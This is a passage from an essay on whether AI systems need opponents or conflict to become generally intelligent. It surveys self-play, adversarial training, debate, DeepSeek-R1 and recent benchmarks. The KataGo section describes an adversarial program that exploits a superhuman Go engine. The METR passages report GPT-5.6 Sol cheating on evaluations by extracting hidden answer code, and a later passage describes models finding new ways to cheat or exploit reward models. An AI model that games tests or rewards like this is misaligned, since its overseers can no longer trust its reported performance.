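PAIRED's loss shows that sorting through random levels can teach a learner at least as much as a purpose-built opponent, and the method is simpler. A defender of rivalry could reply that PAIRED may well have lost because its adversary was hard to train, since it has to learn from scratch how to design a maze, and that a better adversary might win.

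Later work suggests that the opponent is even less essential. In 2024 Alexander Rutherford and colleagues found that methods using the usual estimates of regret often select levels the learner has already mastered. They instead gave each level a priority of p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the learner solves it. The same quantity measures how much a game against an evenly matched opponent can teach. Choosing levels this way did better than existing methods in several simulated worlds, including mazes.

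### An agent that learned alone

DeepMind returned to XLand two years later with the Adaptive Agent. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes a version that trained without other agents, on a pool of 25 billion tasks. The tasks now had hidden rules. For example, a yellow sphere might vanish when it touches a black cube, and a purple cube might appear in its place. The agent has to discover these rules by trial and error, remember them, and use them on the next attempt. The test therefore measures how quickly the agent can learn as well as what it can already do.

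On 30 tasks that the researchers designed by hand and kept out of training, the agent improved over repeated attempts at about the same pace as people did. The people complained that the game was slow to respond, which may have lowered their scores. The agent tried different combinations of objects until it found one that worked, then repeated it more efficiently. It failed some tasks that people could solve, such as one in which it had to use one object as a tool to move another, a situation that was extremely rare in its training.

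The researchers also compared ways of choosing training tasks. Prioritized Level Replay worked much better than choosing at random and somewhat better than a simpler filter, especially when the agent had many attempts at a task. The agent had no opponent, but it did have something like a teacher, because early in training it also learned by imitating a smaller agent that had already trained in the same way.

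A second version trained on a mix of one-player tasks and two-player tasks in which both players shared a goal. None of these tasks set the players against each other. This version learned to divide work with its partner on tasks it had never seen.

The Adaptive Agent is good evidence that a machine can learn to adapt quickly to unfamiliar problems without rivals, or any other agents, in its training. The problems all involve moving coloured objects around a room, so someone who believes that conflict is necessary can fairly reply that this isn't general intelligence, but the same reply applies to the hide-and-seek agents and the 2021 agent. In the 2023 paper, the researchers also report that larger models gained less when the training tasks were simple. They suggest that multi-agent worlds may be particularly important for future progress because their complexity has no fixed limit, but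 they did not test this.

### How a weak player beats a Go champion

Self-play can also leave a very strong program open to exploitation. In 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues studied KataGo, a Go program that learned mainly by self-play and is far stronger than any human. They trained a second program solely to beat a fixed version of KataGo, and it won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

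The attacker is not good at Go, and human amateurs can beat it. It wins by getting KataGo to surround a group of the attacker's stones, so that KataGo's own stones form a ring. It then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo doesn't respond to the danger until it is too late and loses the whole ring. Human experts have learned the trick and, without a computer's help, used it to beat strong Go programs. So an amateur can beat the attacker, the attacker can beat KataGo, and KataGo can beat the amateur, as in rock-paper-scissors.

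Self-play had not corrected this mistake because a copy tends to share the original's weaknesses. If neither side can exploit a ring, the position rarely arises, and misjudging it doesn't lose games. KataGo had played an enormous number of games, but always against opponents that played much as it did. An independent opponent could win by finding positions that KataGo handled badly, and it found one.

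This supports the view that independent opponents offer something that copies don't, but it does not show that they would make a program generally intelligent, or even reliable. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested several defences, one of which trained KataGo in repeated rounds against new attackers. The defended programs resisted old attacks, but newly trained attackers could still beat all of them, mostly with variations on the same trick. Conflict can also produce a very narrow program. The attacker itself trained against one of the strongest Go players in the world and learned little more than how to exploit that player's mistakes.

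### Driving and cooking since 2025

More recent work has tested whether skills learned among other agents still work outside the simulator where they were learned. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Marco Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple trained a program to drive in simulated traffic where the same program controlled all the other cars. During training it drove 1.6 billion kilometres and saw no examples of human driving. The researchers then tested it on three driving benchmarks that other groups had built, including one based on recordings of real traffic, and it did better than the best earlier systems.

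That is a harder test of transfer than moving boxes in the room where the agent trained, and the program trained by self-play passed it. But the skill was driving in both cases. Drivers also have mixed motives, since two may want the same gap in traffic but neither wants a crash. The study doesn't show how much the program gained from that rivalry and how much from the amount and variety of its practice.

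In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025), Kunal Jha, Jaques and colleagues compared two ways to prepare an agent to cooperate with strangers. They used a game in which two players cook meals together in a small kitchen. The usual method is to train an agent with many different partners in one kitchen. Jha and colleagues instead trained an agent with a single partner in a vast number of different kitchens. This agent worked better with people it had never met than the comparison agents did. In this game, varying the kitchen prepared an agent for strangers better than varying its partners did. The players shared a goal, so the result may not hold for rivals.

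DeepMind has also tried another way to build broadly capable agents. SIMA 2, which it announced in November 2025, follows spoken and written instructions in many 3D video games, including some it did not train on. It is built on the language model Gemini, so it starts with what Gemini learned in pretraining, whereas the XLand agents had to learn everything from play.

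## Experiments that add opponents to the training of language models

In the October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, told Patel about two powerful ideas that he thought nobody had yet carried out convincingly with language models. One is to give models a culture of their own, where one model might write a book for others to learn from. The other is self-play. Karpathy pointed out that competition drives much of evolution and that AlphaGo became good at Go by playing against itself. He asked why one language model couldn't invent harder and harder problems for another to solve.

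In the 2010s, OpenAI and others trained agents on video games. Karpathy called that work "a misstep", because he thinks developers need a good language model before they can train useful agents. Researchers who now add opponents to training start with a pretrained language model. This makes their results hard to interpret, because an improvement may come from the opponent or from abilities the model already had but seldom used.

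### Playing games to get better at mathematics

Several groups had tried self-play before Karpathy spoke. In *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning* (2024), Pengyu Cheng and colleagues trained a model with a word game called Adversarial Taboo. An attacker knows a secret word, such as "umbrella", and tries to get a defender to say it without noticing. The attacker can talk about rain but can't say "umbrella". The defender wins by working out the word and announcing it before saying it by accident. They reported that this practice improved the model's reasoning, but they used only one game and trained on batches of finished games instead of updating the model continuously as it played.

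In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on three zero-sum games against an opponent that improved throughout training. The games were tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a tiny form of poker with a jack, a queen and a king), and a negotiation in which two players trade goods that they value differently. Liu and colleagues wanted to know whether the model would get better at mathematics even though the training included no mathematics problems. This question bears directly on Sutskever's later doubt that skill in contests is useful for much else.

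One model plays both sides of a game. At each turn it reads a description of the position, writes out its reasoning and ends with a move. After the game, the winning side gets 1 point and the losing side gets −1. An algorithm then makes the model more likely to produce the winner's reasoning and moves, and less likely to produce the loser's.

The algorithm also has to correct for games that favour one side. Suppose the first player in tic-tac-toe has lately averaged 0.4 points and the second player −0.4. The algorithm subtracts each player's average from their result, so a win counts as 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second. Without this correction, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning, and its score on mathematics fell from 35 to 12 per cent.

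The table gives average scores, in per cent, on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. For comparison, Liu and colleagues trained other copies of each model to imitate 25,000 winning games played by a larger model.

| Model | Before | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
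| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

A model that practised poker and tic-tac-toe got better at competition mathematics. This transfer is much clearer than in hide-and-seek, where the agents gained only a slight advantage on tasks that used the same boxes and ramps. Self-play also did better on average than imitation for all five models.

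Training on Kuhn poker alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score to 43.4, nearly as high as training on all three games together. This counts against the idea that an endless supply of new challenges caused the gain, because Kuhn poker has only three cards and a few possible bets, and two players soon run out of new strategies. The model may have learned something simpler, such as considering each possible case before answering.

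Liu and colleagues found some evidence for this. They used another language model to look for patterns of reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 solutions to mathematics problems. Late in training, the model worked through separate cases in 72 per cent of the games and 71 per cent of the solutions. It calculated expected values in 78 per cent of the games but in only 28 per cent of the solutions. The same patterns appeared in both the games and the solutions, but this does not show that the model needed an opponent to acquire them.

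### Opponents that do not learn

Liu and colleagues also trained models against fixed opponents. Training collapsed when the opponent made random moves. When the opponent was Mistral or Gemini, both language models, the learner improved at first and then levelled off below the self-play model. Its win rate against Gemini was zero after 16 steps of training, 37.5 per cent after 128 and 62.5 per cent after 384. In self-play, the model won between 50 and 53 per cent of its games against a slightly earlier version of itself.

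They conclude that a learner needs an opponent that keeps adapting. The win rates only partly fit this conclusion. By the variance measure, the learner could learn little from its first games against Gemini, because it lost them all. But at win rates of 37.5 and 62.5 per cent, the variance is 0.234, close to the maximum of 0.25. A poor match in strength can therefore explain the slow start but not why progress levelled off later. Progress probably levelled off because the learner had found a weakness in Gemini's play and kept using it.

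Gemini was the more independent opponent because another company had trained it, but the model learned less from training against Gemini than against a copy of itself. The experiment doesn't establish what would happen with an opponent that was both independent and still learning.

### How much would the model have gained without an opponent?

Liu and colleagues do not report the most informative control, which would have used the same amount of computing for reinforcement learning on single-player puzzles. They do mention earlier work by Yunfei Xie and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning on single-player visual games also made a model better at mathematics. So this kind of transfer does not require an opponent, though an opponent might still increase it.

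Much of the ability was present before self-play. Qwen3-4B-Base solved 73 per cent of the problems in MATH500, a standard set of mathematics problems, and self-play raised this to 78 per cent. The three models that had completed only pretraining, or something close to it, gained between 8 and 10.5 points on average. The other two, which had already been trained further to follow instructions or to reason, gained 2 points or less.

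Judging by the game results, one reason may be that self-play taught the model much of what any training in careful answering would have taught it. Before training, the model won fewer games of tic-tac-toe and poker against Gemini than a program that moved at random did, so it was probably failing to follow the instructions as well as playing badly. After self-play, it won 59.5 per cent of its matches across six games, three of which it had never practised. But an ordinary model trained to follow instructions won 57.6 per cent.

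Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Stratagem*, reran SPIRAL with its official code on Qwen3-4B-Base and found smaller gains. On the same eight tests, their average score rose from 33.1 per cent before training to 37.5 after it, a gain of 4.4 points compared with 10.5 in the original. The model solved 3 of the 30 problems in one mathematics competition both before and after training, and its score on another fell from 50 to 45 per cent. However, they seem to have used far less computing. Their set-up took about 30 hours of processor time, compared with about 200 hours on faster processors in the original. The rerun therefore confirms some benefit but can't show whether the original figure was too high.

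Feng and colleagues focused more on a weakness of the reward, which is the same whether a player wins at poker by calculating the odds or by remembering that kings beat queens. They had GPT-4 rate the reasoning in a sample of games, and gave more weight to results when the reasoning was abstract enough to be useful elsewhere. They also rewarded reasoning that developed from one turn to the next. With these changes, the average on the eight tests rose to 43.3 per cent. GPT-4 gained nothing from either side's victory, so its role was closer to a teacher's than a rival's, and its ratings raised the average more than self-play alone had.

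### New games and an equal amount of reading

Li, Zhang and colleagues published a fairer comparison, *GameSmith*, in October 2026. They had language models write 26 new zero-sum games and checked each one, partly by having a second model write the same game from its description and comparing the results. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, then played the games against itself. Smaller models first learned to imitate its reasoning and moves, then improved by self-play.

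In the first stage, Li and colleagues gave a control group the same amount of text from the same larger model, but the text contained solutions to logic, tracking and mathematics problems instead of games. The table shows average scores on 13 tests.

| Model | Before | Imitated solutions to ordinary problems | Imitated SPIRAL's three games | Imitated the new games | New games, then self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
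| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.8 | 60.6 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 67.2 | 68.4 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1 | 53.7 | 42.7 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 65.1 | 65.4 |

For three of the models, training on text from SPIRAL's games worked about as well as training on solutions to ordinary problems, and text from the new games worked somewhat better. For Mistral, the ordinary problems worked much better. The strongest result for games was in mathematics, where Qwen3-4B-Base scored 45.7 per cent after imitating the new games and 40.6 per cent after imitating the ordinary solutions, even though 43 per cent of those solutions were to competition mathematics problems.

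But a model that imitates records of other players' games does not face an opponent itself. Self-play, the stage in which the model did face an opponent, added between 0.3 and 2.8 points with the new games and between 0.2 and 1.9 with SPIRAL's. No group received the same amount of reinforcement learning without an opponent, so even these small gains may not be due to competition.

The variety of games made a bigger difference than self-play for Qwen3-4B-Base. When Li and colleagues drew about the same number of recorded games from 23 families instead of 4, the average score after imitation training rose from 59.1 to 63.5 per cent, so the gain came from the wider range of rules. The work is too recent for other groups to have repeated it.

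### Models that set their own problems

Five months before Karpathy suggested that one model write problems for another, Andrew Zhao and colleagues published a similar method in *Absolute Zero* (2025). In their system, a single language model both proposes programming tasks and solves them. The tasks are to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits some examples. The system runs the code to check both the task and the answer, so nobody has to supply solutions. R-Zero, published by Chengsong Huang and colleagues the same year, divides the work between two copies of a model, a challenger and a solver, which train separately and can therefore come to differ.

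Whether the proposer is a rival or a teacher depends on its reward. A pure opponent's reward would rise with the solver's failure rate. In Absolute Zero, the proposer also earns more for harder tasks, but nothing for tasks the solver never gets right. In R-Zero, the challenger earns most when the solver is most uncertain, which means it succeeds about half the time. R-Zero estimates this uncertainty from how often the solver's answers agree with one another.

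| Solver's success rate | Reward for a pure opponent | Proposer's reward in Absolute Zero | Challenger's reward in R-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 out of 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 out of 8 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 4 out of 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7 out of 8 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 8 out of 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

R-Zero's challenger receives the same reward for a task that the solver nearly always gets right as for one that it nearly always gets wrong. If the solver improves from one success in eight attempts to four, both models receive more reward. Their rewards conflict only when the solver succeeds more than half the time, and the challenger then has to find something harder, as a good tutor would. R-Zero therefore mainly adapts the difficulty of tasks to the solver, with a little conflict. Absolute Zero's reward creates more conflict, but one model plays both proposer and solver and learns from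 both rewards, so it has no separate rival.

*Dr. Zero* (2026) uses a similar proposer and solver to train a system that searches for information, and calls their relationship "symbiotic". As the solver improves, the proposer gets less reward for easy questions, so it learns to produce questions that require more steps.

In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) independently ran Absolute Zero's code with two models and confirmed that the proposer's questions became harder during training. They also replaced the proposer's reward with one that, like R-Zero's, is highest when the solver succeeds half the time. Final accuracy was 2 per cent lower, so the less adversarial reward didn't help, but the difference is too small to show that the more adversarial one was better.

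The researchers' most important test was whether the model had learned to solve new problems. They let the trained model and the original attempt each problem many times and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. Suppose a model solves a problem in 10 per cent of attempts. It will usually fail on its first try, but it has a 99.5 per cent chance of at least one success in 50 independent attempts. If training raises its success rate to 80 per cent, it looks far more capable on a single try, although it could already solve the problem before training.

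Chae and colleagues found that the trained models did better with few attempts, while the original models did at least as well with many. The original models' lead with many attempts was not statistically significant, so self-play had not clearly destroyed any ability. They argue that self-play can only make a model more likely to produce solutions that it could already produce. In principle, a language model gives every possible answer some tiny probability, so this limits what training is likely to find, not what the model could ever produce. They tested only small models, and longer training on larger ones might give a different result.

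Some of these methods stop improving early. According to *SPADE*, R-Zero worked better with two separate models than with one, which is some evidence for independence, but its progress levelled off after a few rounds. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) reports a similar limit for a different kind of self-play, in which a model learns to make its answers harder to tell apart from a set of good examples. Nearly all the improvement over six rounds came in the first three. The paper's explanation is that the method is a form of imitation, so the model has little left to gain once its answers resemble the examples. Liu and colleagues also saw progress slow after extended training in SPIRAL.

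### Programs that fight in a computer's memory

In *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026), a language model creates the competitors but does not compete itself. The competitors are short programs, called "warriors", in the game Core War. Two or more warriors run in the same memory, and a warrior wins by making all the others crash. The memory holds instructions and data together, so a warrior can overwrite an opponent's instructions or copy itself to a safer place.

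The language model writes new warriors and changes old ones, and the system keeps those that fight well. Each round produces a warrior that has to do well against all the warriors from earlier rounds. This makes it harder for evolution to cycle through the same strategies, as can happen in rock-paper-scissors.

Kumar and colleagues tested how general the warriors were by setting them against human-written warriors that had played no part in the evolution. Later warriors tended to do better against these opponents. Warriors from separate runs also behaved more and more alike, which suggests that there are a few good ways to survive against many kinds of enemy.

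Conflict with a growing collection of opponents can therefore produce a program that copes with unfamiliar ones, which KataGo's self-play failed to do in Go. But even a warrior that beats every opponent can only play Core War. The battles change only the warriors, so the language model doesn't become more capable. The model may also have learned about Core War in pretraining, since the game dates from 1984 and hobbyists have published many warriors and guides.

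A good control for the Core War experiment would use the same amount of computing to evolve programs against a fixed, varied set of opponents. This would show how much it matters that the opponents evolve too. A control without any opponents would make little sense, because winning at Core War only means outlasting another program.

### Debating an answer

Language models can also debate a question without further training. In multi-agent debate, several models, often copies of the same one, first answer separately. Each then reads some of the others' answers and can revise its own. After a few rounds, the system usually takes the most common answer. The models may disagree, but they aren't in conflict, because they all aim to answer correctly.

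A vote can improve accuracy without a debate. If five models each have a 60 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 68 per cent of the time. To show that debate helps, researchers therefore have to compare it with a vote on the models' first answers.

Hyeong Kyu Choi and colleagues made this comparison in *Debate or Vote* (2025). Across seven sets of questions, voting alone accounted for most of the gain that other researchers had credited to debate. Voting also takes less computation. Five models that answer once and then debate for two rounds produce 15 answers, whereas a vote needs only the first five. With the same amount of computation, the vote could include three times as many models.

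Choi and colleagues also modelled debate mathematically. Under their assumptions, a round of debate leaves an agent's expected chance of being right unchanged, because others are as likely to talk it out of a correct answer as into one. The children in Tudge's balance-beam study had much the same problem. Debate worked better when Choi's team changed it to favour corrections over new mistakes, but a system needs some way to tell the two apart.

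How the models reach a decision also affects the result. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) found that voting improved results on reasoning tasks by 13.2 per cent, while requiring agreement improved results on knowledge tasks by 2.8 per cent. These figures compare ways of ending a debate, so they do not show how much the debate contributed. The paper also proposes having each model draft an answer before seeing the others' and reducing communication between models, because too much discussion makes their answers alike.

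### Several voices in one model

A single model can also produce both sides of an argument. Junsol Kim and colleagues studied this in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), the basis for the claim by Evans and colleagues that reasoning models hold internal debates. The written reasoning of models such as DeepSeek-R1 often contains questions, replies to them and objections to the model's own suggestions.

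Kim and colleagues found that rewarding correct answers alone makes this behaviour more common, even in models that have only completed pretraining. In another experiment, they first trained some models on reasoning written as a conversation and others on reasoning written as a monologue. The models trained on conversations then improved substantially faster.

Both groups learned from examples of reasoning, and the main difference was whether the examples were monologues or contained several voices. The comparison therefore supports the view that considering objections helps a model reason. But the model had no opponent in any of these experiments, and it had probably learned what an argument looks like from pretraining text.

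## What general models trained mostly without opponents show

Researchers who add opponents to a language model's training start with a model that already has a wide range of abilities, most of which it acquired without opponents. Ordinary language models are therefore the most direct test of whether a learner needs rivals of its own.

### Predicting text and passing checks

In pretraining, a model might have to predict the word that follows "She put the kettle on and made a cup of". An algorithm then adjusts the model to make the actual next word slightly more likely, and repeats this with an enormous amount of text. The text doesn't change in response to the model's predictions, and no opponent chooses it to make the model fail.

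In a later stage, developers use verifiable rewards, which the model earns when its answer passes an automatic check. An unusually well-documented example is DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek let outside scientists examine the model for publication in *Nature*, a step that Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* calls rare for an AI company.

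The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) describes the model's pretraining. The model learned from 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages and e-books, including a lot of mathematics and computer code. DeepSeek did not deliberately add text written by other models, but some of the web pages contained answers from OpenAI's models.

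DeepSeek then trained R1-Zero directly from this pretrained model (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). R1-Zero attempted problems in mathematics, programming and logic. A program compared its mathematical answers with the known ones and ran its code on tests. The model received one reward for being right and another for setting out its reasoning and answer in the required format, but nobody showed it how to reason. Its score on a 2024 mathematics competition for American school pupils rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, well above the human competitors' average. Its answers became longer, and it more often checked its work or tried another approach.

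### Four answers to one question

R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each question. The algorithm scored each answer by comparing its reward with the rest of the group:

score = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

For example, suppose a model gives four answers to 17 × 24. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, leaving aside the reward for format.

| Answer | Reward | Reward minus average | Score |
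|---|---|---|---|
| 408 (correct) | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| 398 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 418 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 308 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The algorithm makes the first answer and the reasoning that led to it more likely in future, and makes the other three answers less likely. If all four answers had been right, or all four wrong, every reward would have equalled the average and the model would have learned nothing. So the model learns only from questions it sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, much as a player learns most from an evenly matched opponent.

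The answers may look like rivals, because their scores add up to zero, as in a zero-sum game, and a correct answer scores less when others are correct too. If three of the four had been right, each of the three would have scored only 0.58. Pupils whose teacher marks on a curve are in a similar position, and they may well compete.

But R1-Zero writes each answer without seeing the others, so no answer can obstruct another the way a pupil can obstruct a classmate by refusing to lend her notes. All four answers also come from a single model with a single goal, and a girl who works out the same sum four times and keeps the method that worked is not in conflict with herself. As the model improves, it can get all four answers right, whereas every game of Go still has a loser even when both players improve.

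R1-Zero often mixed English and Chinese, and was weak at writing and open questions. To make R1, DeepSeek added examples of readable reasoning and, in the last stage, a reward model that scored how helpful an answer was. The reward model had been trained on 66,000 pairs of answers in which another model had labelled the better one. It did not adapt to R1 and was not rewarded when R1 failed, so it was more like an examiner than an opponent. R1 could still learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes and get high scores for poor answers. DeepSeek found that this could happen if such training went on too long, and used this reward model only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps.

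### How broad are current models?

ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a system copes with unfamiliar tasks by putting it in a simple turn-based game without instructions. The system has to discover what its actions do and what the goal is. When the test came out in March 2026, people with no preparation had solved all 135 games, but every leading model scored below 1 per cent, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Extra moves lower the score sharply. Each game's standard is the second-best of ten people playing it for the first time. If that person needs 20 actions for a level and a model needs 40, the model scores (20 ÷ 40)², or 25 per cent.

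In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard set-up, which lets a model carry forward notes it selects. Astra scored 99.9 per cent in another set-up that also preserved its earlier reasoning. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of the levels.

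High scores on ARC-AGI-3 may still exaggerate how well a model handles unfamiliar problems. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the test's format became public and could have trained it on similar puzzles. On a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over the previous version, Opus 4.8. When one of those games combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 did worse than Opus 4.8.

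METR, a nonprofit organisation in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, uses a different measure. It estimates the length of software task that a model can complete, where length means the time a human programmer would need. Timothy Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these estimates:

| Model | Release | Length of task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
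| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The last figure is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, because METR had too few tasks hard enough for the model to fail. Cheating also makes newer models difficult to measure. METR (2026) reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that gave the expected answer. Its estimated task length depended heavily on how METR treated cheating attempts.

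METR published newer results in November 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), which added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that models were weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

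The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests, so it covers a broader range of abilities. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra ranks first with 166 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 second with 164, although Fable is better at software. Google has since released Gemini 4 Carbon, which leads a similar index by one point, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). Each of these models can write, translate, program and solve hard mathematical problems without needing a separate system for each task, like those DeepMind built for Go and chess.

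### What laboratories do not publish

Some narrower models are better documented than the broadest ones. Anthropic has not explained why Opus 5 did so much better on ARC-AGI-3. Even organisations with special access can't always share what they see. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it might help other developers.

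The leading laboratories may therefore use opponents without telling anyone. They could reward one model for finding mistakes in another's work, as Sutskever suggested, or use methods like those of SPIRAL and Absolute Zero. The automatic checks can also create a little conflict. A model may learn to cheat on a test, and after the developers fix the test, further training may lead the model to another way to cheat. This kind of conflict mostly makes a model better at cheating, so developers try to prevent it.

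R1 is a safer example because its training is public. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) describes it as influential among AI researchers, so other laboratories may well use similar methods. But R1 is much less capable than the models of late 2026. The strongest evidence of great breadth therefore comes from other models, for which there is weaker evidence that training involved no opponents.

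R1 is enough, though, to argue that general intelligence doesn't need conflict. It can discuss law, write a program, translate a letter and solve competition mathematics. It learned to do this by predicting text, imitating examples and earning rewards from checks and graders. If a learner could become general only by facing opponents, R1 should have stayed narrow. Anyone who thinks conflict is necessary has to argue either that R1 and its successors are not general, or that the conflict came from somewhere other than opponents in training.

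### Are these models generally intelligent?

Some prominent researchers deny that language models are generally intelligent. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has long argued that models trained on text lack an understanding of the physical world, a lasting memory and the ability to plan. Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, told Patel in 2025 that language models learn to predict what a person would say rather than what would happen, and do not keep learning from their own experience.

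*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, March 2025) has a similar list of abilities. People and other animals perceive and act on a changing world, build and revise models of it, and set themselves new goals. Farrell and colleagues wrote that all AI systems were very far from being able to do this. ARC-AGI-3 tests several of these abilities on a small scale, since a player has to explore, work out the rules, identify a goal and plan. Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and used them to choose its moves. This part of the objection is much weaker now than it was in 2025, although a small turn-based game is far simpler than a kitchen or a street.

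The gap between tests and ordinary work is a better reason for doubt. Timothy Lee notes that most tests consist of self-contained tasks with clear answers, while people at work often have to deal with others, decide what needs doing and change their goals as they go. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's trend with OpenAI's internal figures. From June to October 2026, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly than the trend predicted. METR's staff also had no use for the tests that models designed, which also suggests a gap between test results and useful work.

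Whether these models count as generally intelligent depends on the standard. ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently, and no current model has shown that. But if the standard is breadth, a system that can handle law, programming and unfamiliar games has a good deal of general intelligence.

Even if the sceptics are right, their arguments do not support the claim that general intelligence needs conflict. LeCun wants systems to understand the physical world, and Sutton wants them to learn from the results of their actions. A child who drops a spoon from her high chair twenty times is doing both, without needing an opponent. If these models are not general, they are not a counterexample to the claim, but its defenders still have to show that opponents would provide what the models lack.

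### Conflict inherited from text

Another reply is that R1's training did include human conflict, because the web pages and books it learned from contain court judgments, bad reviews, election speeches and millions of quarrels between strangers. To predict the next reply in a quarrel, a model has to track what each side believes and where the other side's argument is weak. In effect, it practises arguing both sides, although neither side is trying to beat the model.

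Farrell and colleagues' account of language models fits this reply. They think a language model resembles a library or a market more than an intelligent agent, because it lets people use information that others have gathered. A market price sums up what thousands of buyers and sellers know, even though none of them knows it all. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot to help with a job application is indirectly dealing with thousands of earlier applicants. Shalizi (2025), a co-author, describes these models more as "a new form of information retrieval" than as minds. Farrell and Shalizi's *AI as Social Technology* (2026) still calls it a category error to regard them as self-motivated agents in the making.

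Those job applicants were rivals, and so are the sellers in a market. But parents, teachers and friends also taught the applicants to write letters. Farrell and colleagues say that people's ability to learn from the experience of others may be the secret of human evolutionary success, and that imitation would be pointless if nobody invented anything. Their account supports the idea that models inherit their abilities from human society. But they do not say that people have to oppose each other to invent things, so their account leaves open how much of that inheritance came from conflict.

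DeepSeek's own explanation of R1 also suggests that the model inherited reasoning from its pretraining text. DeepSeek says the text contained so many examples of reasoning that the model could already produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning then picked out and improved the good ones. Many of those examples were mathematics and code. A textbook proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, for instance, contains reasoning but no conflict, even if its author had rivals.

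An experiment could test part of this reply. Researchers would remove disputes, including debates, lawsuits, hostile reviews and novels about feuds, from a large body of text. They would train one model on what was left and a second on the original text with an equal amount removed at random, since a model trained on less text usually learns less. If the two did equally well on a wide range of tasks, recorded disputes would not be essential.

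If the first model did worse, the result would be harder to interpret. Arguments contain explanations, evidence and corrections as well as hostility, and a model trained without arguments would lose all of these. The researchers would need a third model that read the same evidence and objections in a friendly form, for example with each lawsuit rewritten as a neutral report on the strengths of both cases. A gap between the second and third models would be better evidence that the conflict itself mattered.

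Another test would train a model only on material generated by a simple program, such as algebra problems. The program could produce millions of correct problems without copying anything people have written. If the model became broadly capable, inherited conflict could not be the explanation. Failure would prove very little, though, because algebra contains no information about dogs, tax or the French language. Text generated by another language model would not work, because a model trained on it would inherit whatever the other model had learned from people. Even the supposedly natural web pages used to train R1 contained some model-generated text.

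DeepMind's Adaptive Agent came close to this kind of test. It learned from a simulated world instead of human writing, so it inherited hardly any human disputes. It shows that a machine can learn to adapt without inherited conflict, but its tasks were too narrow to show that a machine can become as broad as R1 this way.

### Children need far less data

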